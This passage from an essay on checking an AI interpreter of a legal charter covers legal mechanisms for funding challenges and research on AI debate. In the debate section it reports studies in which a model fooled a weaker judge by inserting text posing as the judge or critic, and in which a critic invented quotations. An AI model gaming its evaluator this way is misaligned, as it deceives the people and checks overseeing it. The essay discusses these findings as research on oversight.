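The same challenge is worth 0.3 × 20,000 − 100, or 5,900, to all 1,000 people together in the first year alone. Seventeen of them could split the cost and, on average, gain slightly more than they paid. But they would have to find one another, and each would do better by leaving the others to pay.

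A houseboat family has much more at stake. If the family values its home at 400, its expected result is +20, but it still has a 70% chance of losing 100 that it may not have. In many countries the loser also pays the winner's legal costs. If those are another 100, the family's expected result falls from +20 to −20, and that of the person who paid for the file falls from −94 to −134.

### Suing on the public's behalf

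American law has tried several ways to get such cases started, including letting people sue for the public as well as for themselves. In the early 1940s, federal officials raised the minimum price of coal by 20 cents a ton in a market that included New York State. Congress had created a Consumers' Counsel to protect people who bought coal, but the Counsel did not challenge the increase in court. When an association of New York firms did, the government argued that only the Counsel could represent consumers in court. On that view, consumers could never challenge a price order themselves, even an invalid one.

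Jerome Frank (1943), who also attacked the "fight" theory of trials, let the association sue in *Associated Industries v. Ickes*. He reasoned that Congress may authorise private people to sue in the public interest, and called them "private Attorney Generals". The Supreme Court later set the ruling aside because the dispute had ended, but lawyers kept the phrase. It now covers what Rubenstein (2004), in *On What a "Private Attorney General" Is*, calls "a motley cast of disparate characters".

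The case shows the risk of giving one official the only right to challenge an AI interpreter, since a salaried official can fail to act. But people who are allowed to sue still need money for a lawyer. The right to sue was enough for the coal buyers because their association had already pooled their stakes. The person charged 20 for a file would still expect to lose 94 by suing.

### Making the loser pay

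In American courts, each side normally pays its own lawyer, whoever wins. Fee-shifting rules make the losing side pay the winner's legal costs, and in civil rights and environmental law they usually benefit the people who bring the case.

In *Newman v. Piggie Park Enterprises* (1968), Black customers had sued a South Carolina restaurant business for racial discrimination. The Civil Rights Act let them obtain a court order but not damages, so they had no money to gain by suing. The appeals court would have awarded legal fees only for defences raised in bad faith. The Supreme Court called such a plaintiff a "private attorney general" and held that one who wins should ordinarily recover legal fees.

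Some lower courts then began to award fees to others who had sued in the public interest, even when no statute provided for it. The Supreme Court stopped this in *Alyeska Pipeline Service Co. v. Wilderness Society* (1975) because it thought only Congress could authorize such awards. Congress responded in 1976 with a law that lets courts award a reasonable fee to the "prevailing party" in many civil rights cases.

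In *Ruckelshaus v. Sierra Club* (1983), the Supreme Court observed that virtually all of the more than 150 federal fee-shifting provisions required a party to have some success in a case before it could recover fees. The Court reversed an appeals court's award of fees to environmental groups that had lost a case under the Clean Air Act.

Later rulings narrowed what winners can recover. In *City of Burlington v. Dague* (1992), a Vermont landowner had sued over a neighbouring city landfill, and the trial court added 25% to the lawyers' fee because they had risked earning nothing. The Supreme Court removed the increase. Justice Scalia argued that paying for risk would make weak claims as attractive to lawyers as strong ones. The weakest cases would earn the largest multipliers, because a lawyer who earns nothing after a loss needs 3.3 times the normal fee to break even on a case with a 30% chance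 of winning, and ten times on a case with a 10% chance.

That is a serious argument, but it assumes that a low chance of winning means a weak claim. A correct challenge may also have a low chance if the interpreter is committed to its own reading. In the version of Froeb and colleagues' model with a biased judge, the family had the better reading but won only 18% of the time.

In *Buckhannon* (2001), a care home challenged a West Virginia safety rule, and the legislature repealed the rule before the court decided. The Supreme Court refused to award the home legal fees because no court had ordered the change. It rejected the "catalyst theory", under which a plaintiff could recover fees if the lawsuit had caused the defendant to change course.

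*Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025) extended this rule. Virginia had suspended the licences of drivers who didn't pay court fines, and some of them sued, arguing in part that the state hadn't first given them adequate notice or a proper hearing. A judge found that they were likely to win and issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects a party until trial. It let them drive for sixteen months, until Virginia repealed the law. The Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that they had not "prevailed", because no court had finally decided their claim. Justice Jackson pointed out in dissent that eleven appeals courts had allowed fees after at least some preliminary injunctions.

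How each rule affects the dispute over the file depends on how the successful challenges end. Suppose 30 challenges in 100 succeed. In ten the agency gives in before any ruling, in ten it gives in after a preliminary injunction, and ten reach a final judgment. The challenger saves the 20 in all 30 cases.

| Rule | Challenges in 100 that recover costs | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Each side pays its own lawyer, as in *Alyeska* | 0 | −94 |
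| Costs repaid after any success | 30 | −64 |
| The same, plus the 25% refused in *Dague* | 30 | −56.5 |
| After *Buckhannon*, in most appeals courts | 20 | −74 |
| After *Lackey* | 10 | −84 |
| Costs repaid win or lose, as refused in *Ruckelshaus* | 100 | +6 |

The challenge is worth bringing only under the last rule. Repaying costs after a win is enough by itself only if the chance of winning is at least 83%.

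The drivers in *Lackey* warned that governments would now end cases on purpose to avoid paying, but the Supreme Court called this speculative. A defendant can't end a claim for damages by changing its behaviour, and it can end a claim for a court order only if the behaviour clearly won't return. These limits are less reassuring for a charter, because most people who challenge a reading want it changed and aren't seeking damages.

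An operator could follow the American freedom of information law, under which plaintiffs can recover legal fees when their lawsuit leads an agency to change its position voluntarily. The operator should pay only if the change applies to everyone, because an agency that refunds one person's 20 and keeps charging the others has not corrected the misreading.

### A share of the money recovered

In a *qui tam* suit, a private person sues on the state's behalf for a share of the recovery. The main American law allowing such suits is the False Claims Act, under which people who knowingly defraud the federal government must pay three times the damage plus penalties. The private person, called a relator, is often an employee of the accused company.

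The relator files the suit in secret, and it stays secret for at least 60 days while the government investigates. The government may then take over the case or let the relator run it. A successful relator typically receives between 15% and 30% of the money recovered.

The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* counts 1,297 new qui tam suits in the year to September 2025, up from 980 the year before. Before 2023 there were typically 600 to 800 a year, according to the Whistleblower Law Collaborative, a law firm that represents relators. Qui tam suits accounted for more than $5.3 billion of the $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments. Both amounts were records.

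Some of that money has not been collected. According to the TAF Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*, the total includes verdicts still on appeal, such as one for $1.6 billion against the drug company Janssen. The coalition campaigns for whistleblowers, so it had little reason to play down the record.

In the dispute over the file, a share of the money recovered would easily pay for the challenge. If the agency had to return 20,000 in fees, the challenger would need less than 2% of that to cover the 313 cost. But the houseboat family complains that nobody gave it a hearing, so there is no money to share.

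Opponents argue that qui tam unconstitutionally gives private people the government's power. In *Zafirov*, a case about alleged Medicare fraud, a federal trial judge in Florida agreed, ruling that relators act as government officers but had not been properly appointed. An appeals court reversed the decision on 1 September 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026). It held that relators aren't officers, because their role ends with the case and can't pass to anyone else.

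The appeals court sent two other arguments back to the trial judge: that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, and that the president must take care that the laws are faithfully executed. Every federal appeals court that has ruled on such challenges has rejected them, but three Supreme Court justices have said the Court should consider the question in a suitable case. A founding text could avoid this dispute by stating who may challenge the interpreter.

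The government can also end a relator's suit. In *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, a case about a COVID-19 vaccine trial, Willett (2026) upheld the government's decision to do so. The government had at first let the relator proceed alone, then stepped in to argue that the suit was weak, contradicted public health policy and would be a burden. That power makes sense when the government is the victim and owns the claim. The operator of an AI interpreter should not have a similar power, because a challenge may expose the operator's own mistake.

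### Suits open to any citizen

Some countries let people challenge a law without showing that it has harmed them. In Colombia, any citizen may ask the Constitutional Court to strike down a statute and does not need a lawyer. Other citizens may join the case to attack or defend the law, and the inspector general, an independent official, gives an opinion. Law professors and students have brought many of these cases.

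To deal with weak suits, Colombia's Constitutional Court in 2001 required a citizen's reasons to be clear, certain, specific, pertinent and sufficient. "Certain" means that the complaint must concern something the law actually provides, not a meaning the citizen has invented. The court turns away many suits that fall short. If it notices the fault only at the end, it can decline to rule, which leaves the question open for someone with a better argument. Without this screening, one careless challenger could get a bad law upheld, because a ruling on the merits normally binds everybody.

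From 1990 until the end of 2011, Hungary went further and let anyone ask its Constitutional Court to review any law, even without a personal interest in the result. In its first year the court abolished the death penalty after a campaign group petitioned it. But the court received far more petitions than it could decide promptly. Many were poorly argued, and some waited for years.

Hungary's new constitution ended these petitions in 2012. People can now complain about laws that affect them personally, but a general challenge has to come from the government, a quarter of the members of parliament or one of a few senior officials. A citizen who isn't personally affected can ask the ombudsman to bring a case, but the ombudsman may refuse. Relying on the ombudsman has the same weakness as relying on the Consumers' Counsel in the coal case.

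Neither country pays a citizen for winning. Anyone can sue without having a stake in the case, and doing without a lawyer removes most of the cost. Citizens still have to give their own time, so these suits tend to attract people who care about the question, such as campaigners and academics. Such people are good candidates for challenging a misreading of "home", but may be less likely to notice a fee of 20.

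### Weak suits and bought silence

Rewards attract people who care mainly about the reward, and one objection is that they will file weak suits in the hope of a settlement. American figures partly answer this objection. According to the TAF Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, the year's settlements and judgments totaled $2.29 billion in qui tam suits that the government had declined to take over, which one might expect to be weak. However, the government had also declined the Janssen case, so that one disputed verdict probably makes up about 70% of the total. Large sums from a few suits also don't show that most of the others had merit.

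Lawyers may also settle a case for too little. In a class action, one lawyer sues for a large group, most of whom don't know the case exists. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, warned in the 1980s that such lawyers can accept poor terms for the group in return for high fees, and called them independent entrepreneurs. Law & Liberty's *Can the Rule of Law Afford the Private Attorney General?* adds that in a later book Coffee tries to rehabilitate the private attorney general.

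The False Claims Act limits such deals by requiring the court and the Attorney General to consent before anyone drops a suit. A stricter charter could let the agency pay the challenger any amount but keep the question before the interpreter, with a publicly paid advocate taking over the argument.

The objection that rewards based on money draw attention to money is harder to answer. Health care produced more than $5.7 billion of the $6.8 billion recovered under the False Claims Act, or about 84%. Health care may simply be where most of the fraud is, but the act also offers no reward for finding official errors that cost the government nothing. Under a charter with similar rewards, people would study the clauses about fees and property and mostly neglect the right to a hearing.

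### Paying for an exposed misreading

The operator could instead offer a fixed prize for showing that the interpreter has misread the charter. But the interpreter would be deciding whether it had been wrong, and so whether the challenger got paid.

Even if the interpreter decided honestly, challengers would favour small points. Suppose it accepts 60% of minor corrections but only 2% of challenges to a reading it has used for years. A challenger who spends 100 and has no personal stake needs a prize of 167 to break even on a minor correction and 5,000 on an established reading. A prize of 313 would therefore attract many minor corrections but no challenge to the registered-address test.

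A separate panel should therefore decide on payment. It could include people, and its AI members should come from other developers. The panel could repay the costs of any challenge that raises a serious reading which the interpreter's rulings have never answered, whether or not the interpreter accepts it. Suppose 60% of challenges meet this standard, including all those that win. The prize needed on top then falls from 313 to 113, because

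0.6 × 100 + 0.3 × (20 + 113) is about 100.

The panel could also pay the prize later if another panel adopts a reading that the interpreter rejected. Advocate General Jacobs's proposal in the *UPA* case, for example, influenced the law only after the judges rejected it. A late payment does little for a family that needs a lawyer now, so the panel should still repay costs at once.

A large prize can cause waste by drawing many people to do the same work. The operator might offer 20,000, the full yearly harm from the file fee, and divide it among everyone who raised the point. Up to 60 people could then each spend 100 before the expected gain disappeared, for a total of 6,000 on work that one person could do for 100. The False Claims Act avoids this by generally allowing only the first relator to sue over a given fraud. For a charter, the operator could reward the first person to raise a reading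 and anyone who later adds an important argument.

Because the prize rewards changing a reading, a skilled challenger could also earn it by persuading the interpreter to replace a sound reading with a worse one. The operator should therefore also pay an advocate to defend the existing reading, just as Dewatripont and Tirole's model has paid advocates on both sides.

A public fund should pay for challenges, not the agency that loses. The agency may have relied on the interpreter's reading in good faith, and a large bill would give it another reason to settle with the few people who object. Someone other than the operator should set the fund's budget several years ahead, because an operator who wants a good record would be tempted to cut it after an embarrassing challenge.

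### When a challenge costs almost nothing

The calculations above use a cost of 100 per challenge, but AI systems can now draft one for far less. If the cost falls to 2, the person charged for the file expects to gain 0.3 × 20 − 2, or 4, without any reward. The challenge is worth bringing whenever it costs less than 6. Cheaper drafting could therefore help people with small claims more than fee-shifting has.

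It would also make a prize of 313 far too large. At a cost of 2, someone with no stake in the matter would profit on average from any challenge with more than a 0.6% chance of success. The operator should lower the prize as costs fall, and keep it high only for work that remains expensive, such as finding the people a reading excludes.

An AI interpreter can read thousands of challenges, but a human panel can't. Sorting the challenges by proposed reading would help, because 10,000 complaints about the file fee raise only one question. The panel could then look at the best few arguments for each reading.

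Repeated filing of the same challenge is a greater danger than a large number of different challenges. Someone who files the same bad argument often enough may eventually win, much as a party that can afford hundreds of drafts will probably find a persuasive one. An agency could do this as easily as a citizen. The interpreter should therefore reopen a question only for a new argument or new facts, and a different judge should confirm any change of reading at a second hearing. "New" has to mean absent from the interpreter's record, so that several hundred rulings that merely assumed a reading don't block the first person to question it.

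The operator could also ask for a small deposit and return it even if the challenge fails, unless the panel finds the challenge frivolous. A filer with no stake who spends 2 on a 1% chance of the 313 prize expects to gain about 1. If the filer also lost a deposit of 5 after every failure, the expected loss would be nearly 4. People whom the ruling directly affects should not have to pay the deposit, since a family that has just lost its boat may not have 5 to spare.

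## Do AI debate results carry over to disputes about a legal text?

A fund for challenges is worth its cost only if the arguments it pays for help a judge tell a sound reading of the text from one that departs from it. Researchers have been running debates since 2022 to test whether opposing arguments help judges reach the right answer. These debates have mostly been about short stories, scientific facts, computer code and mathematics, and hardly ever about a legal text.

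### Stories the judge could not read

The early experiments used stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words, as the researcher Julian Michael explains in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Only the debaters had read the story, but they could show the judge certified quotations from it. Debate was usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. A judge who guesses is right 50% of the time in both debate and consultancy.

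Carro and colleagues summarise four studies of debate. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer the questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see. Kenton and colleagues (2024) removed that advantage and found that debate did not reliably beat a judge who answered the question without a debate.

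### People learn from debates, and AI judges mostly don't

Carro and colleagues' own study, from October 2026, had 507 human judges across five versions of the experiment. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Each judge chose between two statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it only supported exploratory research into them. The judge then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges.

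| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| People, judging alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B (a small model) | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes are statistically significant for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma, but not for the others, including Claude Sonnet 4's fall. People who heard a single consultant did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

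Human judges improved but remained far from reliable. The percentages are consistent with 53 right answers from 92 judges, and 92 people tossing coins would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time. Groups did better, although the voting figures come from recounting individual answers, not a separate experiment. Discussion after the debate did not improve people's accuracy (63.0% before the discussion, 62.2% after), and forcing panels of AI judges to agree made their judgments worse. An operator who uses a human panel should therefore count votes rather than ask for a consensus.

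One part of the study resembles the houseboat case. Carro and colleagues told some AI judges to hold a false general belief, then had them judge a specific question that depended on it. Given a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 got 13% of the questions right before the debate and 8% after. GPT-5.2 fell from 17% to 6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but rose only from 4% to 20%.

These judges had conflicting instructions both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons. Some may simply have been obeying the first. But an interpreter told to follow its own precedents has much the same conflict, so the result is a bad sign for letting the interpreter judge debates about its own reading.

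### An attacker alone, or an attacker and a defender

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose 68 judges who already had opinions about COVID-19. Half accepted mainstream views and half were sceptics. They judged claims about the disease, with GPT-4o as debater or consultant. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, and the gain was about the same for both groups. Consultancy left accuracy roughly unchanged, at 61.4% before and 60.0% after.

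The average for consultancy combines two large effects that cancel out. In the sessions where the consultant argued against what the judge already believed, the consultant resembled a critic who attacks every ruling and is therefore right only when the ruling is wrong.

| | Wrong judges who ended up right | Right judges who ended up wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant arguing against the judge's view | 75% | 51% |
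| Debate, judges who began with low confidence | 62% | 12% |
| Debate, judges who began with high confidence | 33% | 13% |

A lone attacker corrected more mistakes than a debate did, but also persuaded half of the correct judges to abandon the right answer. Far fewer correct judges changed their minds when a defender was present. The comparison is rough because the first row mixes judges of all confidence levels, but it suggests that a reviewer who hears only the case against a ruling will raise many false alarms.

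Debate was also least effective with judges who were sure of a wrong answer, correcting only a third of them. An interpreter with several hundred past rulings is probably at least as sure.

### A critic who may agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the judge could see everything. One model wrote a computer program or solved a logic puzzle. A copy of that model, acting as critic, read the answer and said whether it agreed. The judge, a weaker model, then decided whether the answer was right. The baseline was consultancy without a critic.

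Debate raised the judge's macro-F1 score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. In the three pairs that improved, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before, which is what an operator would want from a check on rulings.

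Elasky and colleagues traced the difference to two conditions. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's objection instead of noting it as one more opinion. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairs. As they acknowledge, this is a hypothesis, since it rests on only five pairs. In a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, they add mathematics problems and report that the judge must also have a minimum level of ability.

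The critic in those experiments was free to agree, so it had no need to invent objections to a correct answer. This may explain why false alarms did not rise, and why a single independent critique produced nearly all the benefit while further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. A charter hearing that assigns each advocate a side loses this protection, so it needs the defender more.

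### What training does to the advocates

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the first successful use of debate as a training method, after an earlier attempt did not significantly improve judges' accuracy.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a larger test, in which Google DeepMind researchers trained a model to solve mathematics problems with a weaker model judging its solutions. Without a critic to oppose it, the model learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all of its solutions included passages written as if by the judge or a critic. These tricks did not appear when the researchers trained the model against a critic. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, whereas without the critic it peaked at 72.6% and fell. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%.

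Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. The researchers fixed this with limits of up to 150 words, though this also stopped the critic from explaining subtle errors. They instructed some critics to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode the instructions. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began to invent quotations. The same paper describes a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

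If software checked every quotation in a hearing, it would stop the invented ones, but an advocate could still quibble over wording. The DeepMind critic also learned to do this, and it is harder to recognise as a trick in a legal argument than in a proof.

### When nobody has the answer key

In every result so far, the experimenters knew the right answer, such as whether the program ran or the claim about supersonic flight was true, so they could count mistakes. Carro and colleagues left out subjective questions for this reason. They mention one exception, a 2025 experiment by several of them, which could measure only how persuasive the debaters were. The DeepMind researchers warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one when the truth can't be checked.

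The best reply is that a legal argument contains many claims that a judge can check, even if the conclusion isn't one of them.

| Claim in the houseboat dispute | How a judge could check it |
|---|---|
| The voting clause says "registered address" and the removal clause says "home" | Read both clauses |
| No earlier ruling depended on the difference | Read the rulings, or test the ones an opponent names |
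| The drafters discussed people who live on boats | Search the drafting history |
| The drafters meant something by using two phrases | Compare other clauses, with an uncertain result |
| Protecting people's homes matters more here than a clear rule | No check is available |

The debate experiments are a reasonable guide when the first three claims nearly settle the dispute, as they do for the houseboat, but not when everything depends on the last two, as it might for a tent. This limit matters less to an operator who mainly wants to catch departures, because those cases have answers, even if nobody has written them down.

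In contested cases, the right verdict may be that the text does not settle the matter. Carro and colleagues' judges had to pick one of two statements, and Rahman and colleagues' had to say true or false. The DeepMind researchers allowed draws in early training runs, but the results were no better than without a critic, or were worse. So there is little evidence that a debate helps a judge recognise an open question.

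Researchers can also write questions with known answers about a legal text. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a clause of a real contract from readers, described a dispute the clause would have settled, and asked them to choose the outcome from four options. Across three contracts, six AI models were right 88% of the time, lawyers 59% and other people 55%. The test is fair because the parties had signed the hidden clause, but it measures whether readers can predict a missing clause, which is not quite the same skill as interpreting a disputed word.

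### Everyone can read the charter

Much of the early evidence for debate came from judges who could not see the text being debated, but an AI interpreting a charter can read all of it. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and least when the judge has to give up a belief. If that is right, debate would help the AI interpreter least, because the interpreter already has the whole text and a settled belief about it.

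A human reviewer is better placed to benefit from an advocate, since reading ten thousand pages of drafting history at two minutes a page would take more than 300 hours. An advocate who finds the one page that mentions boats gives the reviewer missing information. A critic can also help when the judge sees everything, as in Elasky and colleagues' three successful pairs.

An AI system may also answer general questions about a rule correctly but fail to apply the rule to a case. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but the older ones still govern most disputes about earlier events. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, gave nine models the facts of real Chinese cases and asked which provisions applied. On a scale from 0 to 1, every model scored above 0.70 when the court had applied the new code and below 0.25 when it had applied an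 older statute. Yet all nine answered more than 80% of general questions about these timing rules correctly.

This is the kind of departure the houseboat family suffered, because the models applied the familiar law without checking whether it governed the case. Huang and colleagues then added a short reminder to consider when the events took place, without stating the rule or the answer. On the older cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from under 0.15 to about 0.5, GPT-5.4's at high effort rose from 0.24 to 0.42, and Claude Opus 4.6's rose only from about 0.02 to about 0.1.

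An advocate who asked "when did this happen?" would presumably have helped too. But the reminder was neutral and took almost no effort, which counts against the view that the benefit comes from opposition. However, someone had to know that timing was the problem to write the reminder. An operator who had never thought of houseboats would not know to remind the interpreter about registration.

### Finding the second reading

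Carro et al. and Rahman et al. gave their debaters both answers, but in the houseboat case the hard part is noticing that "home" has a second meaning that matters. An AI interpreter may not look for one on its own. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that language models tend to give a single unqualified reading where a judge would compare several and explain the choice.

Advocates can do some of this work if the procedure lets them. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) describes LexGuard, in which an AI prosecutor and an AI defender read the same criminal case and each propose the statutes that might apply. The defender looks for missing elements, exceptions and other interpretations. A logic program then decides which of the proposed rules fit the facts. Flattery can't influence the program, but it needs the law in formal terms, so someone would first have to write a formal definition of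 "home", which is the point in dispute.

Elasky and colleagues' critic had an easier task, since it only had to say that an answer was wrong. A reviewer could begin the same way, by objecting that a ruling doesn't address where the family lived. That objection is useful even if the reviewer has no alternative reading to offer.

An AI system assigned to disagree may also fail to do so. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), agents from six model families debated draft constitutions, and one agent sometimes played an adversary called the Hegemon. In two of the families, the Hegemon mostly agreed with the other agents. An operator should test for this before relying on an advocate, for example by checking that it can attack a reading its developer's other models prefer.

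### When the advocates share the mistake

Arbel and Hoffman repeated their test on 119 recent contracts, and the six models chose the right outcome 87% of the time. But all six were wrong on the same five contracts. If each model had made mistakes independently at that rate, the chance of all six being wrong on even one contract would have been below one in 1,000. On two of the five, all six chose the same wrong answer.

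A rough classification by another model suggested that these five clauses all reversed a standard market or legal rule. One let a licensee pass its rights to anyone without asking the licensor. The models were right about 94% of the time when a hidden clause followed the usual rule, and 60% when it did not. The shared mistakes therefore came where the drafters had chosen an unusual rule, and people drafting a founding text may do that on purpose.

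If the advocates and the judge share such a mistake, Elasky and colleagues' first condition fails, because a critic who reads the clause as the judge does will not see the mistake. In a 2025 experiment, Carro's group found that AI debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. So if both advocates think a home is a registered address, the family's advocate will argue the better reading less persuasively.

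One good reply is that an assigned advocate can find an argument without believing it. Similarly, the models in Huang and colleagues' experiment had learned the timing rules but had not applied them. Assigning an advocate works when the model has the relevant knowledge, but not when it has learned the wrong meaning.

The second reply is to use a mix of people and models. In Carro and colleagues' panels of seven AI judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% when the judges were different models, and slightly lowered it when they were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The mixed judges were also assigned different personalities, which may explain some of the gain. Adding people can help more. One of Arbel and Hoffman's follow-up questions was what price a bottle maker could charge for unwanted stock. All 84 of the models' answers were wrong, and 81 were the same. People did much better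 on that question, although they did worse than the models overall.

### Verdicts that change from one run to the next

For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) built 500 questions from American appeals in which a judge had dissented, each giving the facts and the strongest argument for each side. They put every question to three models 20 times, with identical wording and settings meant to remove chance. Claude 3.5 changed its answer about who should win between runs on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. Newer models may be more consistent.

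The models had read both sides' arguments and still gave conflicting answers on different runs. A legal expert compared some of these answers and found no unsound analysis. The models had weighed the same considerations differently from run to run. In cases this close, a single debate could end either way without anyone making a mistake.

The models also agreed with one another far more than with the courts. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 each matched the real outcome just over half the time. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have agreed about 50% of the time, but they agreed 79% of the time. One possible explanation is that they were trained similarly. Another is that the AI-written summaries made one side look stronger than it had in court.

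*Prompting from the bench* (2025) points out that these questions were about who should win a whole case, which involves much more than the meaning of a word. There is some evidence on narrower questions from the legal scholar Jonathan Choi, who put five contested questions of interpretation to GPT-4.1 in 2,000 different wordings each. Arbel and Hoffman recalculated his results and found that the verdict changed in no more than 3% of the wordings on two questions and in roughly 30% to 50% on two others.

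The best reply is that an operator can measure this instability. If an interpreter gives the same answer in 19 runs out of 20 and a debate reverses it, the debate probably caused the change. If the split is 11 to 9, the operator should report the question as open, whatever the outcome of the debate. But measuring instability does not help with a departure, which is likely to be among the steady answers.

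### Planting departures on purpose

None of these studies shows whether opposed advocates would catch a misread charter more often than careful reviewers would. The AI version of Damaska's experiment, in which copies of an interpreter first read rulings that misread a clause, could test this if it also measured how well reviewers find the misreadings.

The experimenters would first need an answer key. Many charters and statutes define their own terms, so they could remove a definition from the text and keep it as the answer, as Arbel and Hoffman did with contract clauses. Some definitions are impossible to guess from the rest of a document, so the experimenters should use only those that most lawyers can recover from the remaining text and the drafting history.

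Next, they would use such rulings to plant a departure in half of the clauses, and the interpreter would keep to a sound reading of the other half. Some of the sound readings should be surprising, because otherwise reviewers could score well by objecting to anything odd. A separate team should do the planting, and nobody else should know how many clauses it altered.

The methods of review should all cost the same. With a budget of six model runs for each clause, the experimenters could compare:

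- six reviewers who work alone and vote;
- six reviewers who also get a neutral reminder to compare each ruling with the words of the text;
- one critic and five reviewers who read the critique;
- two opposed advocates who each write an opening and a reply, and two judges who read the exchange in opposite orders.

The comparison should include the reminder because of Huang and colleagues' results. For human reviewers, the budget would be time and money, and whatever was spent on the advocates would reduce the hours available for reading.

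For each method, the experimenters would measure the share of planted departures it detects and the share of sound readings it wrongly reports. Departures may be rare in practice, and false alarms would then matter a great deal. If 20 readings in 1,000 were departures and the rates matched those of Rahman and colleagues' judges, an attacker alone would expose about 15 of the 20 and raise nearly 500 false alarms. A debate before judges with high initial confidence would expose about 7 and raise about 130. Which is better depends on how much work it takes to recheck each reported reading. To compare the methods fairly, the experimenters should ask judges how confident they are and set each method's threshold so that all of them raise false alarms at the same rate.

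The study would need about 100 planted departures for each method to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 40% from one of 60%. The departures should come from different clauses, because 100 hearings about the word "home" would show only how well advocates do with that word.

Elasky and colleagues have come closest to this design. They hid nothing from the judge, and they counted both the wrong answers it accepted and the right answers it rejected. But they used programs and puzzles, and their main comparison did not count the critic's work toward the judge's budget. Carro and colleagues planted false beliefs, but these were about science and were planted in the judges rather than in a line of rulings. Arbel and Hoffman, as well as Huang and colleagues, used legal texts with an answer key but had no advocates. None of these teams planted a departure in a legal text and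 had advocates argue about it.

A first version of the experiment could use misreadings that models produce on their own, which would include mistakes nobody had thought to plant. Huang and colleagues' benchmark holds nearly 26,000 judgments in which a Chinese court applied an older statute, and leading models in their tests usually chose the new code instead. An experimenter could have one model defend the new code and another the older statute, then compare the judge of that debate with reviewers who get only the reminder.
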